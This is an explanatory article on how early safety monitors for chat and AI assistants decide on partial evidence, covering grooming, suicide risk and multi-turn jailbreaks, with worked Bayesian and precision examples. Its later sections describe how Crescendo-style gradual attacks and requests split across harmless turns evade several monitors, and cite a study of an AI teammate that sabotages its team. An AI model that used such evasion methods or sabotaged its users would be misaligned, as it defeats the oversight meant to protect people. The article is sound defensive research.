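# How early conversational AI safety monitors can act on incomplete evidence of harmful intent

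## Deciding before the conversation is over

A conversational safety monitor reads a conversation as it unfolds and can raise an alarm when the conversation points towards serious harm. Companies run them on AI assistants like ChatGPT, where a person writes to a language model, and on platforms where people write to each other. An alarm is the monitor's decision that the evidence so far justifies some action. The action can be drastic, such as refusing the request, closing the account or calling the police. It can also be slight, such as replying more carefully or adding the conversation to a human reviewer's queue.

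A safety monitor is meant to prevent harm, so it has to act before the conversation is over, with less evidence than a moderator who reads the finished transcript. If it waits until the intent is plain, the user may already have a dangerous answer, or a child may already have agreed to a meeting. But if it acts on the first odd message, most of the people it stops will have meant no harm.

### What the monitor has in front of it

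A turn is one message or, in a chat with an AI assistant, one user message and its reply. The prefix is the part of the conversation that the monitor has seen so far. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes a system for chats between people that classifies the prefix after each new message and either raises a warning or continues monitoring. It cannot declare an ongoing chat safe and stop monitoring, since a predator could then evade it by opening with many harmless messages.

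A monitor for an AI assistant can also read each reply before the user does. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the user's new message and the assistant's draft reply, then passes or blocks the draft. The draft matters because the same series of questions can stay harmless if the assistant answers in generalities and become dangerous if it fills in the working details.

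Monitors cannot see a user's intent. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that has to infer it from the conversation alone. Some systems have a little more evidence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry over safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations. A chat platform may also know the ages its users have stated, although Vogt and colleagues caution that predators commonly lie about theirs.

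### One conversation, two users

In an invented conversation with an AI assistant, the user could be either of two people. Dana has left her partner and fears that he is tracking her movements. Chris's partner has left him, and he wants to know where she goes.

The user begins by asking how phones on a family plan share their location. Almost anybody might ask this, so the monitor can identify only the topic. In the second turn, the user asks whether a phone notifies its owner when someone else can see its location. This question is narrower, but parents ask it, and so do people who have just read about privacy in the news.

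In the third turn, the user mentions a break-up in the spring and says that they and their ex still share an account. This introduces a second person and a possible motive. It rules out the idle reader and makes it more likely that the user is Chris, but it may raise the likelihood of Dana by as much. The monitor now has stronger evidence that something serious is going on, but hardly any more evidence of what it is.

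In the fourth turn, the user asks whether a phone warns its owner when a stranger's tracking tag, the small kind people attach to their keys, is travelling with it. In the fifth, the user asks how long the warning takes to appear. Dana would want to know how long someone could have followed her unnoticed, and Chris would want to know how long he could track someone before the warning appears. A reviewer might begin to lean slightly towards Chris here. In the sixth turn, the user asks whether anyone could stop the warning from appearing. Chris would want to know this so that he could avoid detection, but Dana needs the answer just as badly, because it tells her whether she can rely on the absence of a warning.

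After six turns the monitor has a great deal of relevant evidence and still cannot tell whether Dana or Chris is typing, but it may not have to. Suppose the assistant has drafted a reply that says such warnings sometimes fail, explains how to search a bag or a car for a tag, and names a support service. That reply would help Dana and give Chris very little. If the draft instead explained how to defeat the warning, it would help only Chris. Turn six would then be the closure turn, the first turn at which delivering the assistant's reply would give the user enough to do harm.

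The assistant could also ask what the user is worried about. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* can prompt such a question, as one of several steps between leaving the assistant alone and telling it to refuse. The answer may clarify the user's intent, since later turns can point to a benign purpose as well as a harmful one. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on conversations that open with a seemingly harmful request and later make the user's benign purpose clear. A monitor that blocks at the first turn cuts off the conversation before the user can explain. However, a user with harmful intent can give the same explanation as a benign user.

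Existing monitors make mistakes when faced with this kind of ambiguity. Shen and colleagues show a three-turn conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking that is benign throughout, yet three existing monitors all blocked it, each at a different turn. In a second example, the user moves from securing cryptocurrency payments to building a phishing site. One of the same three monitors blocked that conversation a turn too soon, and the other two let the harmful answer through. The researchers picked both examples, and TurnGate gets both right, so they illustrate the difficulty but are little evidence of how often it arises.

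Signs of suicide risk are scattered in much the same way. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) collects 13,312 conversation segments from Chinese group chats. Models were worse at judging the risk in them when the researchers removed the surrounding messages, and some high-risk cues appeared only after several turns.

### Whose intent, and whose safety

Research on early detection covers at least three situations, and people often discuss them as if they were one.

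Chris is an example of a user who seeks an assistant's help to harm someone else. His intent is in question, and the person who needs protection is outside the conversation and probably doesn't know about it. Because the assistant would supply the means, withholding a reply can remove part of the danger.

When a user is at risk of self-harm, the user is the person to protect. The phrase "harmful intent" fits badly here, even if the user has a plan or is hiding one, because the monitor is meant to detect distress and danger rather than malice. An assistant should refuse to give instructions for self-harm, just as it should for harming others, but the rest of its response should differ. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes pairing the refusal with local crisis resources and efforts to connect the user to other people. OpenAI's policies also treat the two kinds of case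 differently. According to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), human reviewers assess users who appear to be planning to harm others, and may ban them or, if the threat is imminent, refer them to the police. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

In grooming, an adult builds an emotional connection with a child in order to exploit the child sexually. The monitor reads a chat between two people, so there is no drafted AI answer to hold back. It assesses the adult's intent in order to protect the child, and the messages from both are evidence. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early stage in which predators exchange personal information and imitate ordinary conversation. It labels the turns in that stage as not risky because ordinary chats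 contain the same thing. Roblox, a gaming platform with more than 100 million daily users, gives the example of "Where are you from?" The question resembles the openings of known grooming conversations, so the company's Sentinel system may start gathering more information. Users are referred to Roblox's human analysts for a continuing pattern of such messages, not for a single one.

### What waiting costs and what acting costs

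In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because human reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, which was its threshold for doing so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to the Canadian police, the account's holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge some eight months later. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the police under its revised rules. She added that the perpetrator had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public.

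The monitor raised an alarm early. The company closed an account in response but judged the evidence too weak to involve the police. Nobody can say what a police referral in June would have changed.

Acting too readily harms other people. Vogt and colleagues point out that a grooming alert may bring the police to the door of someone who has done nothing, while a missed case may end in a sexual assault. They call the trade-off between early and certain alerts ethically difficult, and leave it to whoever runs the system to decide based on the consequences in their setting. Each wrongful block by an assistant does less harm, though in the invented conversation it would turn Dana away.

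A monitor can also raise a correct alarm but trigger the wrong response. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) examined how one open model, OLMo-2-32b, answered people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only 14% of its replies invited the person to keep talking, and by the seventh turn an invitation was about a sixth as likely as on the first. Someone who turns to a chatbot to talk through such feelings may experience that withdrawal as stigma, even though the response is meant to protect them.

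### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly risky. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly risky | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 84 | 9,896 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations (or users) that are risky, here 0.2%. A false alarm is an alarm on a conversation with no risk, and the table has 84 of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 100, or 16%. Recall is the share of risky cases that get an alarm, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is about 0.27.

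This monitor wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred benign conversations, but more than four in five of its alarms are false because harmful conversations are rare. Accuracy is also a poor measure of its usefulness, since it classifies 99.1% of the conversations correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%.

A base rate of 0.2% is fairly realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Explicit or implicit indicators appear in 0.05% of messages, so it matters which unit a study uses. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

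For the same reason, a monitor's precision on one test set does not carry over to another with a different share of grooming chats. An and colleagues had a test set of 11,733 ordinary chats and 69 grooming chats, and made a smaller one with the same grooming chats but only 690 of the ordinary ones. If the monitor in the table kept its error rates, it would raise about 55 correct alarms on either set. It would also raise about 99 false alarms on the full set, for a precision of 36%, but only about six on the smaller set, for a precision of 90%.

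The table leaves out timing. Suppose five of the 16 alarms on risky conversations were premature, meaning they came before the target turn, the turn at which a study defines an alarm as correct. Recall is 80% if the study counts all 16 alarms, but 55% if it counts only the 11 with the right timing, even though the monitor's behavior is the same. People can also disagree about the right moment. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), when at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained risk, they placed its onset at the same turn only 61.3% of the time.

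### Turns and milliseconds

In research on early detection, latency is the number of turns or posts a monitor has read when it correctly raises an alarm. Vogt and colleagues measured it in messages, and their three systems had median latencies of 18, 44 and 54 on grooming chats that averaged about 2,000 messages. Some metrics give monitors lower scores for higher latency.

Engineers use the same word for computing delay, which is more clearly called processing time. The guardrail model in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check, excluding network delays. Reasoning before answering takes longer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds for a model that writes out a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for one that answers straight away.

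A faster chip shortens processing time but doesn't reduce latency, because the monitor still needs the same number of messages to detect harmful intent. In a grooming chat that lasts for weeks, an extra half-second per message matters little if the slower model detects the danger ten messages sooner. The delay matters more for a monitor like TurnGate, which checks every reply before releasing it. Shen and colleagues chose a small model of four billion parameters partly to keep that delay short.

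## Which moment the monitor is trying to catch

A study of early detection has to choose a target turn before it can measure how early an alarm is. An alarm at the tenth message is early if the danger appears at the fifteenth, but late if it appeared at the third. Researchers have chosen quite different target turns.

The phishing conversation that Shen and colleagues use as an example contains most of the moments a monitor might try to catch. The user first asks how web applications should protect cryptocurrency payments. In the second turn, the user asks how to stop attackers from replaying old transactions and mentions phishing in passing. The mention is the first weak sign of harmful intent, but a security engineer might write the same sentence, and the assistant's reply covers only defence. In the third turn, the user asks how to build these mechanisms into a phishing site so that it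 looks legitimate, and a reader can now infer the intent. The assistant's draft reply contains working details, so delivering it would make the harm possible. The harm itself would occur later, outside the conversation, when somebody lost money to the site.

Of these four moments, the useful targets are the turn at which intent can be inferred and the turn at which harm becomes possible, because the first weak sign comes too early and the harm itself too late. In the phishing example, the two targets are the same turn, since the question shows the intent and the reply provides the means, but often they don't coincide. A user may announce a harmful purpose in the first message and receive only refusals, or may collect every piece of a dangerous recipe without saying why.

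### The closure turn

Shen and colleagues aim at the turn where harm becomes possible, the closure turn, and define it formally. At turn t the monitor has in front of it

xₜ = (hₜ₋₁, qₜ, rₜ)

where hₜ₋₁ is the conversation delivered so far, qₜ is the user's new question and rₜ is the draft reply. Let g be the harmful goal. Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if the information in xₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 if it is not. The closure turn is then

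t* = min { t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }

or infinity if no turn meets the condition. Infinity covers benign conversations and also harmful ones in which the attacker never learns enough. A block before t* withholds an answer that would not yet have enabled the harm, and a block after t* comes too late.

Because the draft reply is part of xₜ, t* depends on the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions. Suppose an attacker needs three facts and asks for one per turn. If the assistant answers each question fully and adds nothing, t* is 3. If its second reply also includes the third fact, t* is 2. If it answers the last question only in generalities, t* is infinite. The questions are the same in all three cases, so a monitor that reads only the questions will either block some harmless replies or let some dangerous ones through.

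The goal g is a harder problem because whoever labels the data knows it, but it is not given to the monitor. In the invented conversation about tracking tags, Dana and Chris could type identical words and receive an identical reply that explains how to defeat the warning. Chris's conversation would have a closure turn, while Dana's t* would be infinite because she has no harmful goal. The closure turn determines when to block a user who means harm, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular user does.

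The concept does not apply to grooming chats, which contain no assistant reply. It can also fit suicide risk less well, because a person at risk may already have the means before writing the first message.

Models rather than people located the closure turns in Shen and colleagues' dataset. An attacking model searched for lines of questioning to achieve a given goal, and a judge model checked after each reply whether the information was now sufficient, stopping the search at the first success. A second model then checked the marked turn and confirmed that the conversation up to the turn before it was still insufficient. The researchers accept that t* can shift with the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge. The choice of judge can matter a good deal. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) replayed 182 unsafe conversations and had two models judge the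 regenerated replies. One model judged 99 of them unsafe and the other 51.

### The malicious question or the unsafe reply

Someone who cares about intent might label the user's first malicious prompt instead. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) compares the two kinds of label on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an assistant to break its safety rules. In its "prompt-only" setting, the target is the first malicious prompt, and the monitor decides before the assistant has written a reply, which saves the compute needed to generate one. In its "prompt-response" setting, the target is the first unsafe reply, and the monitor reads the reply before deciding.

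With prompt labels, an attack succeeds if the conversation continues past the first malicious prompt. With response labels, it succeeds if at least one unsafe reply reaches the user. If an attacker asks something malicious at turn 2 and the assistant refuses until turn 5, when it gives an unsafe reply, then a block at turn 2 is exactly on time under prompt labels but three turns early under response labels. If the assistant never gives an unsafe reply, a monitor that never blocks has still failed under prompt labels, but it has made no error under response labels.

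Results can differ widely depending on which moment the monitor is meant to catch. On conversations built from human attackers' prompts, Zhang and colleagues allowed their monitor to halt 5% of benign conversations. An unsafe reply then got through in 19.8% of attacks, but 61.6% of attacks continued past the first malicious prompt. The label does not explain the whole gap, since some of it arises because a prompt-only monitor has no current reply to read.

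The better label depends on what the alarm is for. If the monitor can only withhold replies, the first unsafe reply is the natural target, because nothing dangerous has reached the user before then. A company that also wants to find dangerous users, who may try again with another assistant, has reason to care about the first malicious question even if its own assistant refused it.

Labels for malicious questions can be distorted by hindsight, though. In the conversations that Zhang and colleagues generated, the attacking model had been given the objective and labelled its own prompts. The human raters in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), who marked attack intent turn by turn in 2,177 dialogues, also knew the attacker's objective from the start. A person who knows that a conversation leads to bomb-making will see intent in an opening question about fertiliser.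 A monitor trained on such labels may learn to raise alarms that the conversation so far does not justify.

People who lack that knowledge find intent hard to read. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) saw a single prompt, wrote down what they thought the user wanted, and judged whether it was harmful. Their agreement on harm, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels matched the source dataset's labels only 72% of the time, with most of the disagreement on adversarial prompts. The researchers had picked difficult prompts, so ordinary traffic should be easier, but the difficult prompts are the ones where the exact target turn matters.

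### Stages of luring

For grooming chats, An and colleagues take their target turns from luring communication theory, a 2007 account by Loreen Olson and colleagues of how predators entrap children. Their labels divide a chat into three stages. The first is the exchange of personal information, which resembles ordinary chat. In the second, also called grooming, the predator introduces sexual topics. In the third, called approach, the predator tries to arrange physical contact. A fourth label covers lines that fit none of these. Annotators applied the labels to the victim's messages as well as the predator's.

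Only grooming and approach count as risky turns, because they begin and escalate the entrapment. Leaving out the first stage reduces false alarms. But if the first risky turn is the one that introduces sex, a monitor can be correct only once sexual talk with a child has begun. An alarm that stopped the predator just before that message would count as a mistake. The target comes before a meeting, the harm that An and colleagues most want to prevent, but after some harm has already happened.

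A harmful conversation has at most one closure turn, but a grooming chat can have hundreds of risky turns, and an alarm on any of them counts as correct. An alarm on a harmless remark counts as wrong, even if the remark follows many risky messages.

The stages also don't arrive in a neat order. For *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012), a psychologist labeled 75 chats using a different six-stage scheme, in which the request to meet was supposed to come last. Predators repeatedly raised the subject of meeting before the other stages had finished. Building a relationship was also more prominent in the chats than sexual talk. A monitor that treats sexual language as the start of danger could therefore miss an earlier attempt to arrange a meeting. The "children" in these chats were adult volunteers running sting operations,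 so the pace may have been different with real children. Only one psychologist labeled the chats, so there was no second set of labels to compare.

### One label for the whole conversation

Most data on early risk do not mark a target turn. Each conversation, or each user's whole history, has a single label, and researchers measure how soon a monitor predicts it.

First, they lose the ability to recognise a premature alarm. An and colleagues used two methods to score a detector like the one Vogt and colleagues had built. Its F1 was 0.355 when an alarm anywhere in a grooming chat counted as a success, but only 0.089 when the alarm had to fall on a risky turn. The detector had often flagged the right chats before the evidence appeared.

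Whole-conversation labels also make poor training material. Researchers commonly cut a long chat into segments and give every segment the label of the whole chat. As An and colleagues point out, risky messages can be sparse in a segment, so small talk about school can become a training example of grooming. A similar problem appeared with AI assistants, where a model that Shen and colleagues trained on whole-conversation labels blocked 63% of harmful conversations before the closure turn, compared with 41% for TurnGate.

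Latency also becomes hard to interpret. If the count starts at a user's first post, an alarm at post 30 has the same latency whether the first sign of trouble came at post 3 or post 29.

The MentalRiskES 2025 competition asked teams to identify users at high risk of a gambling disorder as early as possible from their Spanish-language posts on Telegram and Twitch, with about 60 short messages per user. The organisers had labelled each user as high or low risk from the complete posting history. In *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder*, Thompson and Errecalde (2025) describe the entries from their laboratory at the Universidad Nacional de San Luis (UNSL) in Argentina, which took the first two places. They also object to what the task measured.

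The usual penalty for late alarms was designed for data in which a "negative" user is not at risk. In this competition, every user gambled in some way, and the negatives were people at lower risk. Thompson and Errecalde argue that early detection therefore had to mean recognising when a user crossed a threshold into something more serious, rather than noticing a risk soon after it appeared. The labels do not record when that happened, so nobody can say whether an alarm at post 10 was prompt or premature.

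The data partly support them. The two groups shared 735 of their 1,000 most frequent words. All three UNSL systems flagged the same 22 of the 77 low-risk users in the test set, many of whom wrote about financial speculation or reacted intensely to wins and losses. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and the top-ranked system classified only 57% of users correctly. Muddled labels would produce results like these, but so would a lack of evidence, since the messages averaged seven words.

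Thompson and Errecalde suggest that a late alarm on a low-risk user whose posts have become ambiguous might be acceptable as prevention, but that an alarm on almost no evidence is a more serious error. They would also like each user's detection deadline to be based on that user's behaviour, which would require someone to mark when the signs of risk emerged.

### How far people agree about the turn

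People may not be able to mark that moment consistently. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, found that agreement between annotators was about 0.05 kappa lower for conversations than for single exchanges. The researchers attribute this gap to annotators being unsure when in a conversation the risk emerged. However, the gap was almost as large in a first round that checked domain validity rather than risk, so longer texts may simply be harder to judge.

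Subramanian and colleagues report results that look more encouraging. Two people independently read 182 finished conversations and marked the user turns that were essential evidence of an unsafe outcome. Both judged 117 of the conversations at least partly unsafe, and in 108 of those they marked at least one of the same turns. This task was easier than finding an onset because the annotators could mark several turns, needed only one in common to count as agreeing, and had already seen how the conversation ended.

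The most direct evidence comes from *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Five psychologists read 662 synthetic conversations, averaging 14 turns each, and marked any turn that showed a risk of self-harm or harm to others that called for clinical action. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. On Gwet's AC1, agreement was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80). AC1 gives higher scores than alpha when one label is rare, and most turns were safe.

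The disagreement about onset was sometimes large. The psychologists chose the same first turn in 61% of risky conversations, but their choices were one turn apart in 13% and further apart in 25%.

The monitor in the same study first flagged risk at the reference turn in 55% of unsafe conversations, not far below the 61% rate at which the psychologists agreed with each other. It was late in 35% and early in 2%. The lateness is partly due to the labeling, because a turn counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it, so the reference onset was the earliest turn any of them chose. Allowing a margin of one turn would raise the psychologists' agreement to 75%, so a monitor scored without that margin is penalized for differences that also occur between experts.

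## How evidence builds up from turn to turn

Few conversations contain a message that settles what the user wants. A monitor usually has to combine several messages that someone who means harm is only somewhat more likely to send than someone who doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine them. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives prior odds of 1 to 999.

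Each turn then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after turn t = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₜ

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a harmful user would write the turn, divided by the probability that a benign user would. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the user is harmful, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In the invented conversation about tracking tags, the mention of a break-up has a ratio of about 1 because Chris and Dana are about equally likely to write it.

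Suppose that one user in 1,000 is harmful, and that a harmful user is three times as likely as a harmless one to write each turn. After six turns, the odds that the user is harmful are 3⁶ to 999, or 729 to 999, which is a probability of 42%. The seventh turn raises it to 69%.

| Turns read | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 59% |
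| 5 | 20% | 93% |
| 7 | 69% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 95% | 99.9% |

With the lower base rate, the probability first passes 50% at turn 7 and 90% at turn 9, compared with turns 3 and 5 with the higher one. Given the same messages, a monitor applied to everybody therefore needs four more turns to reach either threshold than one applied to a group in which harm is common.

### When turns repeat each other

The calculation treats turns as independent once the type of user is known. In real conversations, each turn depends on the ones before it, so the correct ratio for message mₜ is

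LRₜ = P(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, harmful) ÷ P(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁, benign)

Someone who has just asked whether a phone warns its owner about a tracking tag may well ask next how long the warning takes, whatever their purpose, so the second question is weaker evidence as a follow-up than it would be by itself. Suppose the first turn has a likelihood ratio of 3, but each later turn has a ratio of only 1.5 once the monitor allows for what came before. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of harmful intent is then 3% after seven turns and doesn't pass 50% until turn 16. A monitor that multiplied by 3 at every turn would greatly overestimate the probability after seven turns, putting it at 69%.

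Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly neighbouring turns resemble each other in 202 conversations between people and AI assistants. The correlation between one turn's score and the next ranged from −0.39 to 0.92 across 66 measures, and was highest for running totals. By Schessl's most conservative formula, 500 turns with a correlation of 0.94 carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. The formula is for statistical tests on such scores, so it doesn't show how much to discount evidence from correlated turns when applying Bayes' rule. The data also come from only four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns.

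In Schessl's data, 40% of the variation in how the assistant's replies were labeled for manipulation lay between conversations rather than within them. Users' messages may cluster in a similar way. If a novelist spends an evening plotting a murder for a book, nearly every message may look alarming for the same innocent reason, and a monitor that treats each message as new evidence counts that reason repeatedly.

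Dependence between turns can also make the simple calculation understate the evidence of harmful intent. An attacker may split a forbidden request into questions that each have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though very few benign users would ask all of them. Multiplying these ratios would leave the odds almost unchanged, because it misses the evidence from the combination of questions.

### Ways to combine weak signals

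Monitors use classifier scores in place of the true likelihood ratios, which they do not have. Their designers choose how much of the conversation each score covers and how to combine the scores.

The simplest method scores each message alone and keeps the highest score. Harmless messages can't lower the score of a blatant request, but five weakly suspicious messages score no higher than the most suspicious one. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with scoring several messages together. It uses GradSafe, a detector that pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. The text scores highly if the change resembles the one that known unsafe prompts produce.

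Sheta and colleagues report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attack. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 537 human-written jailbreaks and 2,000 real chats of similar length, AUROC was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for three messages at a time and 0.74 for all the user's messages at once. They attribute the decline to harmless text diluting the signal. However, the order reversed with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.56 on single messages and 0.59 on the full set.

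Single-message scoring fails when no message looks suspicious. Crescendo, an automated attack, opens with harmless questions and builds gradually on the assistant's answers. Sheta and colleagues' single-message detector had an AUROC of 0.50 against 149 successful Crescendo attacks, no better than chance. The detector read only the user's messages, and the harmful material was typically in the assistant's replies.

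A sliding window scores the last few turns together and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. It can connect a question with the one before it, but an attacker can spread the request over more turns than the window holds. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) varied the window length in a trivia game where an AI teammate began by helping and later sabotaged the team. OpenAI's o3 model judged the teammate's behaviour correctly about 82% of the time, whether given ten rounds or five. Without extra training, none of the models detected any sabotage when given one round at a time.

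A monitor can also combine message scores with a formula, but averaging is a poor choice. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the suspicious behaviour continues (Corll, 2026). Corll's paper, *Peak + Accumulation*, instead starts with the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious, plus bonuses for variety, escalation and repetition. Four messages that each score 0.5 then give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The total reflects persistence only in part, because a single message scoring 0.5 also gives 0.95, and harmless messages lower the share. The formula caught 91% of 588 attacks, nearly all of them assembled from known attack phrases, and flagged 1.2% of benign conversations. It caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks Corll tried, because they contained no such phrases.

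Other monitors keep running measures of how the conversation develops. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) track an AI agent's accumulated risk, any recent burst of risky actions, and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something to an outsider. The last measure links two actions that may each be ordinary on their own. They tested the framework on simulated sessions.

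### Carrying a memory forward

A recurrent network learns what to remember. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, convert each user message into a list of numbers that represents its content, then use it to update a second list, the hidden state, which carries over from turn to turn. For each number in the state, the update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × h̃ₜ

where hₜ₋₁ is the old value, h̃ₜ is a proposed new value and zₜ lies between 0 and 1. If zₜ is near 0 the network keeps its memory, and if it is near 1 the network overwrites it. A classifier then reads both the state and the latest message, so that a blatant request still registers immediately. In principle, such a network can learn that a repeated question adds little, which simple multiplication cannot. It can also learn to forget something that later turns out to matter.

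On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.84, with recall of 0.83 and precision of 0.86. The best of nine other systems had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext raised its correct alarms after 4.24 turns on average.

These results don't show how much the memory itself contributes. Albrethsen and colleagues, who work for the company Highflame, trained DeepContext on multi-turn attacks, some from the same collections as the test set, though they excluded the test conversations. Attacks made up 21% of the test set, and the reported precision and recall imply false alarms on about 3.5% of benign conversations. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

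The remaining option is to re-read the whole history at every turn. This keeps all the earlier evidence available, but it takes more computation as the conversation grows, and long histories can distract the model. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the full conversation or only its last five turns. Three did better with the shorter version, and the fourth did equally well with both. One of the three was Meta's Llama Guard 4, whose F1 rose from 0.42 with the full conversation to 0.51 with the last five turns.

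In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), Qwen3Guard, a language model that re-read the full transcript, did better than the paper's own recurrent network. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997 and the recurrent network reached 0.92. Every conversation had only three user turns, so there was little harmless text to dilute the signal. Neither method is clearly better in general. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much, since a small version of Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.70 on the same transcripts.

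### How early the signal appears

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested how much a monitor's performance drops when it sees less of a conversation. Their system, PsychoPass, converts each message into a point in a space with up to 4,096 dimensions and treats the conversation as a path through those points. It then measures the path's shape, such as its total length, how direct it is and whether it doubles back. A simple classifier makes a prediction from these measurements.

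The task is to predict whether an attack will succeed. Every conversation in the study is a Crescendo attack by one language model on another. An attack is labeled positive if the target model eventually gave an answer that a third model judged to have met the harmful objective, and negative otherwise. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) warns that datasets differ on whether a positive label means an attempted or a successful jailbreak. The difference is crucial here because a perfect detector of harmful intent would give all these conversations the same high score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

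Ozmen and Majumdar began with 7,525 attacks of up to eight turns, of which 69.6% succeeded. To make the lengths equal, they kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926, of which 21.9% succeeded. They then removed turns from the end one at a time and retrained the classifier each time.

| Turns visible | PsychoPass AUROC | Llama Guard 4 AUROC |
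|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Removing the last turn lowered PsychoPass's AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.67, about as much as it varied between runs with different random splits of the data. PsychoPass still performed above chance with just two turns, so some of the signal appears early. Llama Guard's scores are a weak comparison, because Meta built it to recognise harmful content rather than to predict whether an attack will work.

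An AUROC of 0.70 means that, given one successful and one failed attack picked at random, PsychoPass scores the successful one higher 70% of the time. That is too unreliable to justify action by itself. With all six turns visible and the standard cut-off, PsychoPass caught 72% of the successful attacks, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct 22% of the time. An alarm therefore multiplies the estimated odds that an attack succeeds by about 1.7, less than a single turn does in the worked example. If 1 in 1,000 users were harmful, an equally weak alarm would raise the probability that a user is harmful from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

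### When length gives away the answer

Before Ozmen and Majumdar made the conversations equal in length, PsychoPass had an AUROC of 0.991 because it could classify nearly all of them correctly by length alone. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always used all eight turns. Removing the turn count from the classifier's inputs made no difference, because the total length of the path also grows with every message.

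A classifier that relies on a conversation's final number of turns is useless for early detection, because that number is unknown until the conversation ends. At turn 3, a monitor can't tell which conversations will reach turn 8, though the number of turns so far can still be evidence.

The bias can also favour long conversations. In CoSafe, a public dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns gives a perfect AUROC of 1. One of their own scores, based partly on how far a conversation drifts from its opening topic, had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this dataset. Its AUROC fell to 0.083 when they compared the same attacks with benign chats that also had three user turns. This is far below chance because the benign chats changed topic more and so nearly always scored higher than the attacks.

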